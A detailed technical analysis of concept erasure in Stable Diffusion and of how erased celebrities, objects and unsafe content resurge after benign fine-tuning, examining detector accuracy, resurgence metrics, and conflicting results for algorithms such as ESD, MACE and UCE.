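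The object set has only 40 pictures, five each of eight things such as trout, roses and lobsters. If the batch size is the same, 1,000 steps use each object picture about six times as often as each celebrity picture. This may partly explain differences between the celebrity and object results.

The researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights after erasing concepts with UCE, but used LoRA for the other algorithms. Full fine-tuning can change the weights more, so the test was probably harsher for UCE.

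### Recognising celebrities

The Giphy Celebrity Detector (GCD) is an open-source program that GIPHY (2019) built to label animated clips for its search engine. It finds the faces in an image, then uses a neural network to label each face with one of about 2,300 celebrity names. GIPHY reports 96.8% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face-recognition test. On images of almost 1,000 popular celebrities, 98% of the detector's answers were correct, but it left a quarter of the images unanswered, whereas resurgence experiments count every image, including the hard ones.

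The detector can miss a face or give it the wrong name. *ForceForget* (2026) shows examples of both among generated portraits. In a resurgence experiment, either mistake counts as successful erasure, so erased-concept accuracy tends to be too low.

Even the unedited model doesn't score 100%. In Lu et al.'s results, it scores 96.5% for the 100 celebrities to erase and 93.9% for the 100 to retain, although they describe the detector as more than 99% accurate on their generated celebrities, a figure Suriyakumar and colleagues repeat. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, uses other celebrities and a single prompt, "a photo of" the person. The detector recognised about 90% of the unedited model's images of the celebrities to erase and 79% of its images of other, randomly chosen celebrities. If an erased celebrity came back completely, the score would return to about these levels.

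Researchers can raise this starting point by filtering the prompts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test that keeps a prompt only if the detector correctly recognises the people with at least 99% confidence before any erasure.

### Recognising objects

To classify images of objects, Suriyakumar and colleagues use CLIP, the model whose text encoder also processes Stable Diffusion's prompts. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors. Each image gets the candidate label whose vector is closest to its own.

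CLIP classification is accurate on average, but less so for some concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tested CLIP with 65 candidate labels on 100 generated images of each of five targets. CLIP labelled 97% of the images correctly, but only 90% of the dog images. On average, it gave a target's label to only 0.55% of the images of other targets. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), the unedited model scored 100% on "cat" but 84% on "panther". Accuracy also depends on wording. Lu et al. measured 98.6% for the ten CIFAR-10 class names but 83.6% for their synonyms, and only 76% for the synonyms of "automobile". Suriyakumar and colleagues include synonyms in their object test, so even a concept that returned completely might score well below 98.6%.

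This method always picks one of the candidate labels, even if none of them fits. Suppose an algorithm redirects "airplane" to "sky", and the candidates are the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The classifier might well label a picture of an empty sky "airplane", and the picture would count as a failed erasure.

*Z-Erase* (2026) criticises relying on classifiers alone, because they can miss subtle traces of a concept and may not distinguish a clean erasure from a degraded image. It also uses human ratings of how cleanly the concept was removed and how well everything else was preserved. Degraded images could be a particular problem when many concepts are erased. If erasing 100 names lowers image quality, the detector may miss faces that a person would still recognise. If fine-tuning then improves the quality, those faces would count as resurgence even though they never fully disappeared.

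### Five measures and an invented example

Let $a_0$ be the accuracy on the original model's images of the listed concepts, $a_1$ the accuracy just after erasure, and $a_2$ the accuracy after fine-tuning. The simplest measure of resurgence is $a_2$ alone. The resurgence gain subtracts whatever the erasure failed to remove, and the recovered share compares the gain with how much the erasure had achieved:

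$$\text{gain} = a_2 - a_1, \qquad \text{recovered share} = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{a_0 - a_1}.$$

Suriyakumar and colleagues report $a_1$ and $a_2$ side by side. Li and colleagues report each score after fine-tuning along with the gain, which is the change from the score before fine-tuning.

Two other measures count concepts instead of images. Let $p$ be the chance that a concept on the list is gone after erasure and back after fine-tuning. Then

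$$\text{expected number of returns} = Np, \qquad P(\text{at least one return}) = 1 - (1-p)^N,$$

where the second formula assumes that concepts return independently of one another.

These measures can give different answers about the same algorithm. In this invented example, the original model draws every concept perfectly, and each concept is either fully recognisable or completely gone. When the algorithm is used to erase five concepts, it fails to erase one, fine-tuning brings back two, and two stay gone. With ten, it fails to erase four, fine-tuning brings back three, and three stay gone. With 100, it fails to erase 60, fine-tuning brings back 20, and 20 stay gone.

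| Concepts erased (invented data) | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gain | Recovered share | Expected returns | Chance of at least one return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 50% | 2 | 92% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 50% | 3 | 97% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 50% | 20 | over 99.9% |

As the list grows, accuracy after fine-tuning rises, the gain halves, and the recovered share stays the same, while the number of concepts that return rises tenfold. The recovered share is the best guide to whether erased concepts become less stable in longer lists, because it excludes concepts that the algorithm never removed. A provider that has promised removal to everyone on the list would also want to know how many concepts to expect back.

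The chance of at least one return rises with $N$ even at a constant rate, as does the expected number of returns. If $p$ is 2% for every $N$, that chance is 10% for five concepts, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. So "resurgence is more likely when you erase more concepts" can be true even if each concept's own chance of returning stays the same.

The 87% holds only if the concepts return independently, which is doubtful because they all share the same weights and go through the same fine-tuning run. In the extreme case where either all the concepts return or none do, the chance of at least one return is 2% for any $N$. The expected number of returns is still $Np$, because that formula doesn't require independence.

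Counting how many concepts return also requires a rule for when a concept has returned. A 20-point gain in average accuracy over 100 celebrities could mean that 20 of them appear in every image, or that all 100 appear in one image out of five. If a celebrity counts as returned when the detector recognises them in at least half of the images, 20 have returned in the first case and none in the second. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers would need to report results for each concept.

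### Ceilings, floors and unequal starting points

An accuracy that is already close to the original model's has little room to rise. MACE's accuracy rises 35 points with 100 celebrities, from about 4% to 39%, while SalUn's rises only 8 points with objects, from 83% to 91%, so SalUn looks far more stable by this measure. But if the unedited scores from Lu et al. are the ceilings, MACE recovers 38% of the gap between its starting accuracy and the ceiling, and SalUn recovers about half, which makes SalUn look somewhat less stable than MACE.

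This ceiling effect can hide growth in resurgence. If an algorithm erases less thoroughly as the list gets longer, $a_1$ rises and leaves less room for a gain. The recovered share corrects for this, but it becomes unreliable when erasure has had very little effect. If $a_0$ is 96% and $a_1$ is 94%, a random change of one point in $a_2$ moves the recovered share by 50 percentage points.

An accuracy of 0% doesn't show how thoroughly a concept has been erased. Two models may both score zero even if one retains a trace of an erased face just too weak to recognise and the other retains none. Erasing more concepts could therefore leave stronger traces of each one in the weights without changing the accuracy measured before fine-tuning.

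Very low rates are also hard to measure with few images. UCE's accuracy of 0.4% for ten erased celebrities corresponds to one image in 250. If the true rate were 1% and the images were independent, a test with 250 images would still give an accuracy of 0% about 8% of the time. With 2,500 images, this would almost never happen. A small amount of resurgence is therefore easier to detect with 100 names than with ten, because the test uses more images.

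Some concepts are harder to erase than others. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), many algorithms did badly on some or all of cats, dogs and frogs but had no trouble with golf balls, gas pumps and tench (a fish). Cats appear in Suriyakumar and colleagues' list of five objects but in none of their single-object tests, so the list of five may be harder for reasons besides its length. A cleaner comparison would follow the same concepts through every list. For example, Adam Driver is on the celebrity lists of 5, 10 and 100, so comparing how often the model generates him again after each erasure would rule out differences between people.

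### Checking what the model can still draw

Accuracy on erased concepts means little without accuracy on retained ones, because a method can lower the first by damaging the model's images in general, even if they are still far from pure noise. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared seven erasure methods on objects and artistic styles. STEREO was the most thorough on ordinary prompts, reducing accuracy on erased concepts to 0%, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 53%. UCE's accuracy was 4.4% on erased concepts and 75% on unrelated ones.

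Researchers need to measure retained-concept accuracy before and after fine-tuning. If recognition accuracy rises by 20 points for both erased and retained celebrities, fine-tuning may have repaired general damage to the model's ability to draw faces. If it rises only for the erased ones, that explanation is less likely. One flaw in the celebrity test is that all ten people in the fine-tuning set are among the hundred retained celebrities. If accuracy for those ten rose from 85% to 100% and nobody else's changed, average retained accuracy would rise by 1.5 points, even though the model had only got better at drawing people it had just trained on.

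Lu et al. combine accuracy on erased celebrities, $\text{Acc}_e$, and retained ones, $\text{Acc}_s$, into a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2}{(1-\text{Acc}_e)^{-1} + (\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}}.$$

A model that outputs noise gets an $H$ of zero, as it should. But because $H$ combines both accuracies, a rise in $\text{Acc}_s$ can offset resurgence. Suppose fine-tuning raises $\text{Acc}_e$ from 5% to 20% and $\text{Acc}_s$ from 75% to 90%. Erased celebrities then appear four times as often, yet $H$ rises slightly, from 83.8% to 84.7%.

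For celebrities, Lu et al. and *Set You Straight* (2025) also report the share of pictures that contain a face. This helps because the detector counts both a portrait of a stranger and a picture with no person in it as successful erasure, but an algorithm that maps celebrities to "a person" is supposed to produce only the first. In Lu et al.'s tests, ESD often produced pictures without faces.

Many studies also test general image quality with everyday captions from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 5,000 captions and one random seed to compute FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. These checks can detect a broken model but little else. *Erasing with Precision* found that such metrics hardly differed between methods, except for SDD. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most COCO concepts have little to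 do with the erased ones, so the tests miss damage to concepts similar to those erased. In *EMMA*, after MACE erased an object, accuracy was 92% on randomly chosen other objects but 79% on similar ones, such as a motorbike when "bicycle" was erased.

### What a fixed fine-tuning budget holds constant

The celebrity test fine-tunes every model on the same 250 pictures for the same number of steps, no matter how many celebrities were erased. This matches a provider's situation fairly well, since users fine-tune for their own purposes and don't adjust their training to the number of concepts the provider erased.

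The number of fine-tuning pictures per erased name still falls from 250 to 2.5 as $N$ grows from 1 to 100. The fine-tuning set is also not equally "unrelated" to every list, because it includes Kate Upton and only the list of 100 includes Kate Bosworth and Kate Winslet. This may not matter much, since the study's first version found that similarity between the fine-tuning and erased celebrities made little difference, but it tested this only with ten erased names.

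The same number of fine-tuning steps can also change some models more than others. If a longer erasure does more damage, the model starts with a larger error on the fine-tuning pictures. Larger errors usually produce larger gradients, so the same 1,000 steps may move the weights further. To separate this effect from that of the number of concepts, researchers could vary the number of steps at each list length and record how many a concept takes to return. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of steps only for MACE with ten erased celebrities, so we can't tell from their data whether concepts from longer lists return after fewer steps.

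## Experiments that erase more concepts and then fine-tune

After erasure with ESD, resurgence clearly gets worse as more concepts are erased. Whether this also happens with MACE is unsettled, because Suriyakumar and colleagues have reported opposite results. In the October 2024 version of their paper, they tested only MACE, on the four celebrity lists and on lists of up to five objects, and described resurgence as particularly severe for long lists. They added ESD, SDD and UCE in February 2025, and SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff in a later revision. In both later versions, they reported clear growth in resurgence for ESD and said that the number of concepts did not affect the other algorithms, including MACE.

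The number of erased concepts was a secondary subject of the study. Neither the October 2024 abstract nor the one Suriyakumar and colleagues submitted to a 2025 workshop mentions it. The graphs for the six algorithms other than ESD are in an appendix, with almost no discussion.

A graph can look flat because resurgence is the same for every list, or because the scores are already close to zero or to the unedited model's. The meaning of "was not affected" therefore depends on where each algorithm's scores lie.

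### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The celebrity rows for Stable Diffusion v1.4 are for the list of 100 names, and the v2.1 rows are for the same test on the newer model.

| Model and test | Algorithm | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4, celebrities | ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 80.6 | 98% |
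| v1.4, celebrities | MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 34.9 | 38% |
| v1.4, celebrities | UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| v1.4, objects | SalUn | 83% | 91% | 8 | about 51% |
| v2.1, celebrities | ESD | 29.1% | 92.9% | 63.8 | at least 90% |
| v2.1, celebrities | SDD | 80.4% | 93.4% | 13.0 | at least 66% |
| v2.1, celebrities | UCE | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 | at least 0.2% |

The recovered shares for v1.4 are based on the unedited model's scores from Lu et al., which are 96.5% for these 100 celebrities and 98.6% for the ten CIFAR-10 objects. The shares for v2.1 are based on an assumed score of 100% for the unedited model. Its real score is probably lower, which would make the true shares higher.

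ESD's erasure of 100 celebrities hardly survived fine-tuning at all. The final score of 95.0% is within two points of the unedited model's.

Incomplete erasure can explain only a small part of the increase in ESD's scores as the list of erased concepts grows. Before fine-tuning, ESD left the erased celebrity recognisable in 14.4% of images when it erased the longest list. Even if it erased shorter lists perfectly, this would account for at most 14.4 points of the difference between the final scores for the longest list and the shorter ones. Any increase beyond that must come from fine-tuning.

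The comparison across celebrity lists is also less confounded for ESD than for MACE or UCE. ESD doesn't redirect names to a mapping concept, so the switch from "a woman" for the single name to "a person" for the longer lists can't affect it. The growth could still come from the different people on each list or from less training per name.

ESD's score is already 95.0% at 100 names, which leaves almost nothing more to recover. A test with up to 500 names would therefore probably show the scores levelling off after 100, but that would not mean ESD had become stable.

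The results on v2.1 show that ESD's weakness is not limited to one model. However, they cover only one list length, so they cannot show whether resurgence also grows with the number of erased concepts on v2.1. They also do not include MACE, the algorithm for which results on a second model would have been most useful.

### The conflict over MACE

After fine-tuning, MACE scores 39.1%, far from both zero and the unedited model's 96.5%. If its score is about the same for shorter lists of erased concepts, this is the best evidence in the study that an algorithm can have substantial resurgence that doesn't depend on the number of concepts. The study's October 2024 version reported the opposite for MACE.

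Suriyakumar and colleagues introduce the later MACE graphs in the appendix, in the same sentence as the graphs for the other algorithms. They do not explain the change there or mention the earlier result.

The fine-tuning images are an unlikely cause, since the October 2024 version and the later one list the same ten celebrities, five prompts and 25 images per person. Faulty erasure of the longest list is also an unlikely cause, since the later version's starting score of 4.2% nearly matches the 4.3% that Lu et al. reported for MACE on the same 100 names.

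MACE's settings are a more plausible cause. The October 2024 version includes an experiment with ten erased celebrities that varied $\lambda_1$, the weight on preserving other words in MACE's first step. Raising $\lambda_1$ above 0.001 increased the share of images in which the detector recognised the erased person from below 39%, the later version's result for 100 names, to more than half. If the settings differed between lists or between versions of the study, they could therefore have produced a trend or hidden one. Lu et al. changed some of MACE's settings with the length of the list, and Suriyakumar and colleagues took their celebrity settings from Lu et al.

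The later version also reports MACE's erased-concept accuracy after erasing ten names, but only for two tests with less fine-tuning than usual. Accuracy was 12% with the full 250 images but only 20 training steps instead of 1,000, and 16% with the full 1,000 steps but only 50 images. More steps and more images both increased resurgence, so the score for ten names with the full amount of each should be above 16%. The score for 100 names is 39%. Erasing 100 names instead of ten therefore doubled resurgence if the full score for ten is close to 20%, but made no difference if it is close to 40%.

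Fine-tuning could also produce a small upward trend by repairing the model generally. In October 2024, the researchers found that fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on retained concepts, except for a slight rise with the longest lists (five objects or 100 celebrities). Fine-tuning may therefore have repaired some general damage, which would also make erased faces easier to recognise.

But such repair is too small to explain most of MACE's resurgence. In Lu et al.'s test with 100 names, MACE lowered accuracy on retained celebrities from 93.9% to 84.6%. Complete repair would add about nine points, whereas accuracy on the erased celebrities rose by 35 points. Other measures in the October 2024 version also show no general improvement. The match between ordinary captions and their images stayed almost the same after fine-tuning, and FID got slightly worse.

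Some of the disagreement may come from word choice. A moderate rise for MACE could have looked severe when MACE was the only algorithm in the study, but negligible next to ESD, whose final score for 100 names is 95%.

The later result deserves somewhat more weight, because the researchers reached it after comparing MACE with other algorithms and kept it in the next revision. But that revision may reuse the MACE runs from February 2025, so it isn't necessarily an independent replication. A new experiment would have to keep MACE's settings fixed and track the same people across every list.

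### Which fine-tuning images these results cover

The celebrity scaling tests use images of other celebrities for fine-tuning. Resurgence might be much weaker with images from a different domain, however many celebrities are erased. In the October 2024 version, fine-tuning on objects brought back far fewer of the celebrities erased with MACE than fine-tuning on other celebrities did. The growth in resurgence with ESD may therefore matter less to someone who fine-tunes a model on pictures of furniture than to someone who fine-tunes it on portraits.

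In the October 2024 version's test with ten erased celebrities, resurgence was about the same however closely the people in the fine-tuning images resembled those erased. The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar each of 10,177 celebrities was to the erased ten, and the similarities ranged from 0.17 to 0.80. They divided this range into low, middle and high groups and sampled celebrities from each for fine-tuning. A longer erasure list is also more likely to include someone who resembles a person in the fine-tuning images, but this result seems to rule out such resemblance as a cause of resurgence.

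The researchers describe scoring each candidate by the *lowest* of its similarities to the ten erased celebrities, which makes the test weaker than it looks. For example, a candidate who closely resembles Adam Driver (similarity 0.8) but has little in common with another person on the list (0.2) would score 0.2 and go into the low group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a close match with one erased person brings that person back. A list of 100 names offers many more chances for such a match than a list of ten, so close matches may still be one reason resurgence grows with the number of names erased.

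### UCE stays close to zero

The study gives exact scores for UCE at three numbers of erased concepts. The researchers fine-tuned each edited model in two ways, changing either only the cross-attention layers or all the weights. Ranges over the three runs are in brackets.

| Celebrities erased with UCE | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning cross-attention | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
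| 5 | 0.0% | 0.4% (0.4–0.4%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.4%) |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% (0.0–0.8%) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0%) |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% (0.1–0.1%) | 0.3% (0.2–0.4%) |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe UCE as highly robust on all four celebrity lists, and these scores support that description. Training the cross-attention layers directly did not undo UCE's edit, even though UCE makes its edit in those layers.

The rows differ by only a handful of images. For the lists of five and ten names, a score of 0.4% is a single image. The 0.1% for five names after full fine-tuning corresponds to one image in one of the three runs. Of the 2,500 images for 100 names, two or three showed a recognisable celebrity before full fine-tuning, and between five and ten did afterwards.

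Some of these may be accidental matches. UCE is supposed to produce a portrait of no particular person, but the detector can still label that portrait as a celebrity. If its labels were spread evenly over its roughly 2,300 names, about one in 2,500 images would match the erased name by chance. Its mistakes are probably not spread so evenly, and a few accidental matches in 2,500 images would not be surprising.

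The scores do not show whether the small rise at 100 names is a real increase or chance. If the true rate after full fine-tuning were 0.3% for every list, three runs with ten names would produce about two recognisable images in total on average. They would produce none about 10% of the time, assuming the images are independent. The zero for ten names is therefore compatible with a constant rate.

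"Not affected" means something different for UCE than for MACE. UCE's scores are at the bottom of the scale, and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning were not enough to raise them. This is reassuring for a provider whose users fine-tune about that much, but it doesn't show whether erasing more concepts leaves more information about each face in the weights.

### SDD and SalUn have little room to get worse

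SDD has the opposite problem. With 100 names erased from v1.4, it left the erased person recognisable in 56% of images, so fine-tuning could add at most about 40 points before reaching the unedited model's score. On v2.1, SDD's starting score was 80.4% and varied by almost nine points between runs.

On v2.1, ESD's score rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and SDD's from 80.4% to 93.4%. Both probably ended close to what the unedited model would have scored. SDD's smaller gain is not a sign of stability, because SDD had removed less to begin with.

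In earlier experiments, SDD also erased artists less thoroughly as the number to erase grew. If the same happens with celebrities, resurgence would be growing even if the gain stayed constant.

SalUn's object scores are similarly high. The recovered share of 51% is based on a ceiling of 98.6%, which is probably too high for a test that includes synonyms. If the test gave equal weight to the class name and each of three synonyms, the unedited model would score about 87%, based on figures from Lu et al. SalUn scores 91% after fine-tuning, so the objects it erased may have come back completely.

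The ceiling also differs between objects. With the same equal weights, the unedited model would score about 97% for "bird" but only 81% for "automobile", mainly because of the synonyms for "automobile". The single-object tests include both objects, but their scores after fine-tuning are not directly comparable, because "automobile" could return completely and still score lower than a "bird" that had only partly returned.

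For Scissorhands, EraseDiff and SalUn, the study shows selected images of Andrew Garfield, Iron Man and an automobile. Each concept disappears after erasure and returns after fine-tuning. Resurgence can therefore occur with these algorithms, but a few selected images cannot show whether it becomes more common as more concepts are erased.

### Copyrighted characters and unsafe content

The scaling test covers only celebrities and objects, both from Lu et al.'s benchmark. Suriyakumar and colleagues added tests on copyrighted characters and unsafe content after the October 2024 version of their paper, but those tests have no comparable series of lists.

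With unsafe content, the number of erased concepts would be hard to vary on its own in any case, because the categories tested (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment) are broad and overlap. An image of an assault could belong to several of them, so erasing "violence" may also remove part of "harassment". Erasing four categories instead of one would change both the number of concepts and how much of the same material the algorithm had to remove. The October 2024 version left out nudity because the images can be sensitive and unpredictable and there are no agreed standards for handling them responsibly. The later test also leaves it out.

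The v2.1 results suggest what a scaling test with characters would run into.

| Test on Stable Diffusion v2.1 | Algorithm | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | ESD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Copyrighted characters | SDD | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Copyrighted characters | UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe content | ESD | 15.5% | 78.0% |
| Unsafe content | UCE | 65.2% | 71.5% |

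Two of the three algorithms scored zero on characters both before and after fine-tuning. Erasing fewer characters could hardly lower that score, so testing shorter lists would show little about the effect of the number of concepts. ESD's zero after fine-tuning is also doubtful. The study gives it a spread of 3.3 points, but accuracy can't be negative, so the average could be zero only if every run scored zero, which would leave no spread. The zero may be a median or a misprint, and some characters may have returned.

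UCE succeeded with celebrities, but the results for unsafe content show that neither its celebrity results nor ESD's are a safe guide to other kinds of content. The unsafe-content test uses prompts for which a classifier had judged at least 70% of sample images inappropriate. UCE scored 65.2% before fine-tuning, which suggests that it removed very little. ESD removed much more, but most of what it removed came back after fine-tuning.

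### Incidental resurgence with three and five objects

Incidental resurgence is the only measure for which the study gives numbers for every algorithm with both three and five objects erased. The researchers erased the objects from v1.4, fine-tuned the model, and prompted it for objects it was supposed to keep. The table shows their rates converted to cases per 2,000 prompts, with the spread between runs.

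| Algorithm | Three objects erased | Five objects erased |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 0 |
| MACE | 6.0 ± 6.2 | 8.0 ± 4.0 |
| SDD | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 15.4 ± 18.6 |
| UCE | 7.4 ± 1.6 | 0.6 ± 1.2 |
| SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff | 0 | 0 |

Resurgence does not grow consistently with the number of concepts erased. The averages for MACE and SDD rise, but by less than the spread between runs. SDD's spread for five objects is larger than its average, so a single run probably produced most of the cases.

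More cases would be expected with five erased objects than with three, even if each object were equally likely to intrude in both tests, because five wrong answers count instead of three. At a constant rate per object, MACE's 6 cases would become 10 and SDD's 9 would become 15. The actual averages are 8 and 15.4, so neither suggests that an object becomes more likely to intrude when the algorithm erases more objects with it.

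UCE's fall from about seven cases to fewer than one is larger than the spread, but it could come from the choice of objects. The list of three contains "automobile" but not "truck", and the list of five contains both. If the retained objects are the remaining CIFAR-10 classes, a truck prompt that produces a car counts as incidental resurgence in the three-object test. In the five-object test, "truck" is also erased, so that prompt is no longer counted. Trucks and cars are easy to confuse, so removing this pair could lower the count considerably. Adding "cat" to the erase list would tend to raise the count, because a dog prompt that produces a cat would then be included.

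## Experiments on why the algorithms differ

In several other experiments, Suriyakumar and colleagues kept the number of erased concepts fixed and varied one thing at a time, such as the strength of the edit, the weights it changes, or the fine-tuning images. From the results, they drew two explanations for why some erasures last longer than others: small changes to the weights are easy to undo, and UCE's direct edit to cross-attention is hard to reverse. Neither readily explains why resurgence grows with the number of erased concepts for ESD but not for SDD, since both algorithms train the model by gradient descent. A third possible explanation, still untested, is that ESD trains less on each concept when it has more concepts to erase.

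### Weaker edits come back more

In the October 2024 version of the study, the researchers suggested that an erasure lasts longer if it leaves the weights far from their original values. Their main evidence is an experiment on $\lambda_1$, the preservation weight in MACE's first step. They tried values from 0 to 1, and values above 0.001 left the erased celebrities recognisable in more than half of the images after fine-tuning.

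A simplified version of that step shows why such a small value can matter. Suppose MACE has one embedding $e$ to redirect, and the preservation terms together act like $\kappa$ copies of the identity matrix. Let $\Delta$ be the change to the weights and $d = W(e^g - e)$ the change in output that MACE wants. The step then minimises

$$\lVert \Delta e - d \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \kappa \lVert \Delta \rVert^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta = \frac{d\,e^T}{\lVert e\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\kappa}.$$

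If $e$ has length 1, the weights move a distance of $\lVert d\rVert/(1+\lambda_1\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, raising $\lambda_1$ from zero to 0.001 halves that distance, and raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 cuts the distance to 9% of its value at $\lambda_1 = 0$.

But the output moves towards its target by the same fraction, $1/(1+\lambda_1\kappa)$, so an edit that moves the weights half as far also redirects the output half as far. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the celebrities came back because the weights were close to the original ones or because the first step had erased less. Some of the celebrities recognised after fine-tuning may already have been recognisable before it.

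The formula also gives a reason to expect the mapping concept to matter. The October 2024 experiments also varied this setting, for ten celebrities and for "ship". If the original model responds similarly to a name and its mapping concept, $d$ is small and so is the edit. The distance explanation would therefore predict more resurgence for a celebrity mapped to "a person" than for one mapped to something very different, such as "sky".

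### Does distance predict relearning?

The best outside support for the distance explanation comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made small networks forget particular training images, such as unusual pictures of airplanes. Accuracy on those images fell to about 50% after unlearning. With many unlearning methods, accuracy then rose to nearly 100% when the researchers fine-tuned the networks on only the remaining training images. It stayed at 50% for a network that had never seen the forgotten images, so the recovery must have come from information left in the weights.

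Networks whose weights had moved further from the original resisted this recovery better. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that push the weights away from the original, and these were much more resistant than methods that only change a network's outputs or internal representations. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that moving the weights further causes the resistance, though making a classifier forget a few hundred images is very different from erasing a celebrity from Stable Diffusion.

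In experiments on language models, however, the distance that unlearning moved the weights only weakly predicted recovery. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured how much forgotten text 30 unlearned models could reproduce after further training. The rank correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that had moved further always recovered less. When the researchers left out models made with their own method, it was −0.10. In one comparison, a pruning method moved the weights 127 times as far as a method called NPO, but the pruned model regained nearly twice as much.

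Their alternative measure asks which weights moved. It is high when the edit falls on weights that are important for the forgotten material and unimportant for everything else, and its correlation with recovery was −0.78. (The further training in this test included some of the forgotten text, so it was harsher than benign fine-tuning.)

Chen and colleagues give a simple reason why location should matter, and it carries over to cross-attention. Suppose a fine-tuning caption contains a word with embedding $c$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's output, $Wc$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $g c^T$. A training step of size $s$ changes the output for an erased name $a$ by

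$$-s\,g\,(c \cdot a).$$

If the two embeddings are perpendicular, a step of any size does not change the output for the erased name. In the two-dimensional UCE example, fine-tuning on the retained celebrity, $(0,1)$, would not change the output for Celebrity A, at $(1,0)$. It would change the output for Celebrity B, at $(1,1)$, by the same amount as the output for the retained celebrity.

This describes only the direct effect on one matrix. Fine-tuning usually changes other layers too, and those changes can restore a face even when the names don't overlap. But the argument suggests that how much of the erasure fine-tuning undoes depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

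### What the fine-tuning images change

The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights may explain why fine-tuning on objects brought back fewer of the celebrities MACE had erased than fine-tuning on other celebrities did. If only proximity to the original weights mattered, any fine-tuning that moved the weights equally far should have been about equally harmful. Celebrity captions probably resemble the erased prompts more than object captions do, since they contain people's names and the same phrases, such as "a portrait of".

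By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on celebrities who resemble the erased ones should bring back more of the erased celebrities, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found no clear effect of similarity. They may have missed an effect because they used each candidate's *lowest* similarity score.

The object version of the test shows this problem. The researchers compared the classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with more classes, with the five erased objects (automobile, ship, bird, cat and truck). The least similar group included "motorcycle", along with "tulip", "bowl" and "mushroom". A motorcycle is clearly related to an automobile, even though it is not much like a cat. All the similarity scores were between 0.68 and 0.84, so the groups did not differ much.

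In the celebrity version, the range was much wider, but the researchers generated the fine-tuning pictures with a diffusion model that may not have been able to draw everyone. Their groups included Eike Batista, a Brazilian businessman, and Ratan Tata, an Indian industrialist. If the model drew a generic face for some names, the pictures would not have had the intended degree of resemblance. A better test would use people the model can draw and look at each erased celebrity separately.

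### A little fine-tuning is enough

MACE scored 12% for ten erased celebrities after 20 fine-tuning steps, which suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to draw their faces. If each step used one picture, the model saw at most 20 pictures, none of an erased person. If the score before fine-tuning was about 4%, as it was for 100 names, those 20 steps added about eight points, compared with 35 points from 1,000 steps for 100 names.

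How far the weights moved is less able to explain, on its own, why resurgence was weaker with 50 images than with 250, because the number of steps was the same. A more varied set may move the weights in more directions, including some that happen to restore an erased face. The model may also memorise a small set, after which the gradients shrink and the weights move little. Measuring how far the weights moved in each run would help distinguish these possibilities.

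If 20 steps already have a visible effect, 1,000 may be too many for comparing lists of different lengths. If 1,000 steps brought back nearly every erased concept at every length, the curve would be flat even for an algorithm that becomes more fragile with each added name.

### Which weights ESD changes

For ESD, the researchers compared training only the cross-attention layers, training everything else, and training all the weights, using one celebrity and one copyrighted character, Iron Man. Resurgence was worst when the erasure trained everything except the cross-attention layers. Training only those layers reduced it, and training all the weights reduced it slightly more.

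The comparison only partly supports the distance explanation. Training all the weights probably moves the model further than training cross-attention alone, and it protected slightly better. But the cross-attention layers are a small part of the network, and changing them protected better than changing all the other weights. Whether the edit changes how the model responds to the concept's name seems to matter more than how many weights it changes.

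The researchers write that resurgence was very high in both tests, but in their results for v1.4, the model drew Iron Man only 10% of the time after ESD and fine-tuning. Molmo, a multimodal language model, judged these images by answering two questions about who was in them. If the 10% figure is right, there was little resurgence for the choice of weights to reduce.

The description of the celebrity test is more relevant to how resurgence changes with the number of erased concepts. If resurgence is already very high when ESD erases one celebrity, erasing many makes it worse but is not the original cause. It would also mean that ESD cannot lastingly erase one name even when all of its training is devoted to that name.

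### Is a closed-form edit harder to reverse?

Suriyakumar and colleagues noticed that concepts resurged more with the training-based algorithms than with UCE, with the hybrid MACE in between. They conjecture that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the concept's name directly to a more general concept. MACE relies on training to suppress the name, which may leave its erasure more vulnerable to further training.

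The celebrity results fit this order, but the other tests on v1.4 fit it less well. Each cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | ESD | SDD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0.0% → 35.5% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 2.3% → 3.0% |
| Iron Man | 0.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 10.0% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Unsafe content | 54.7% → 84.0% | no usable images | 27.5% → 31.9% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

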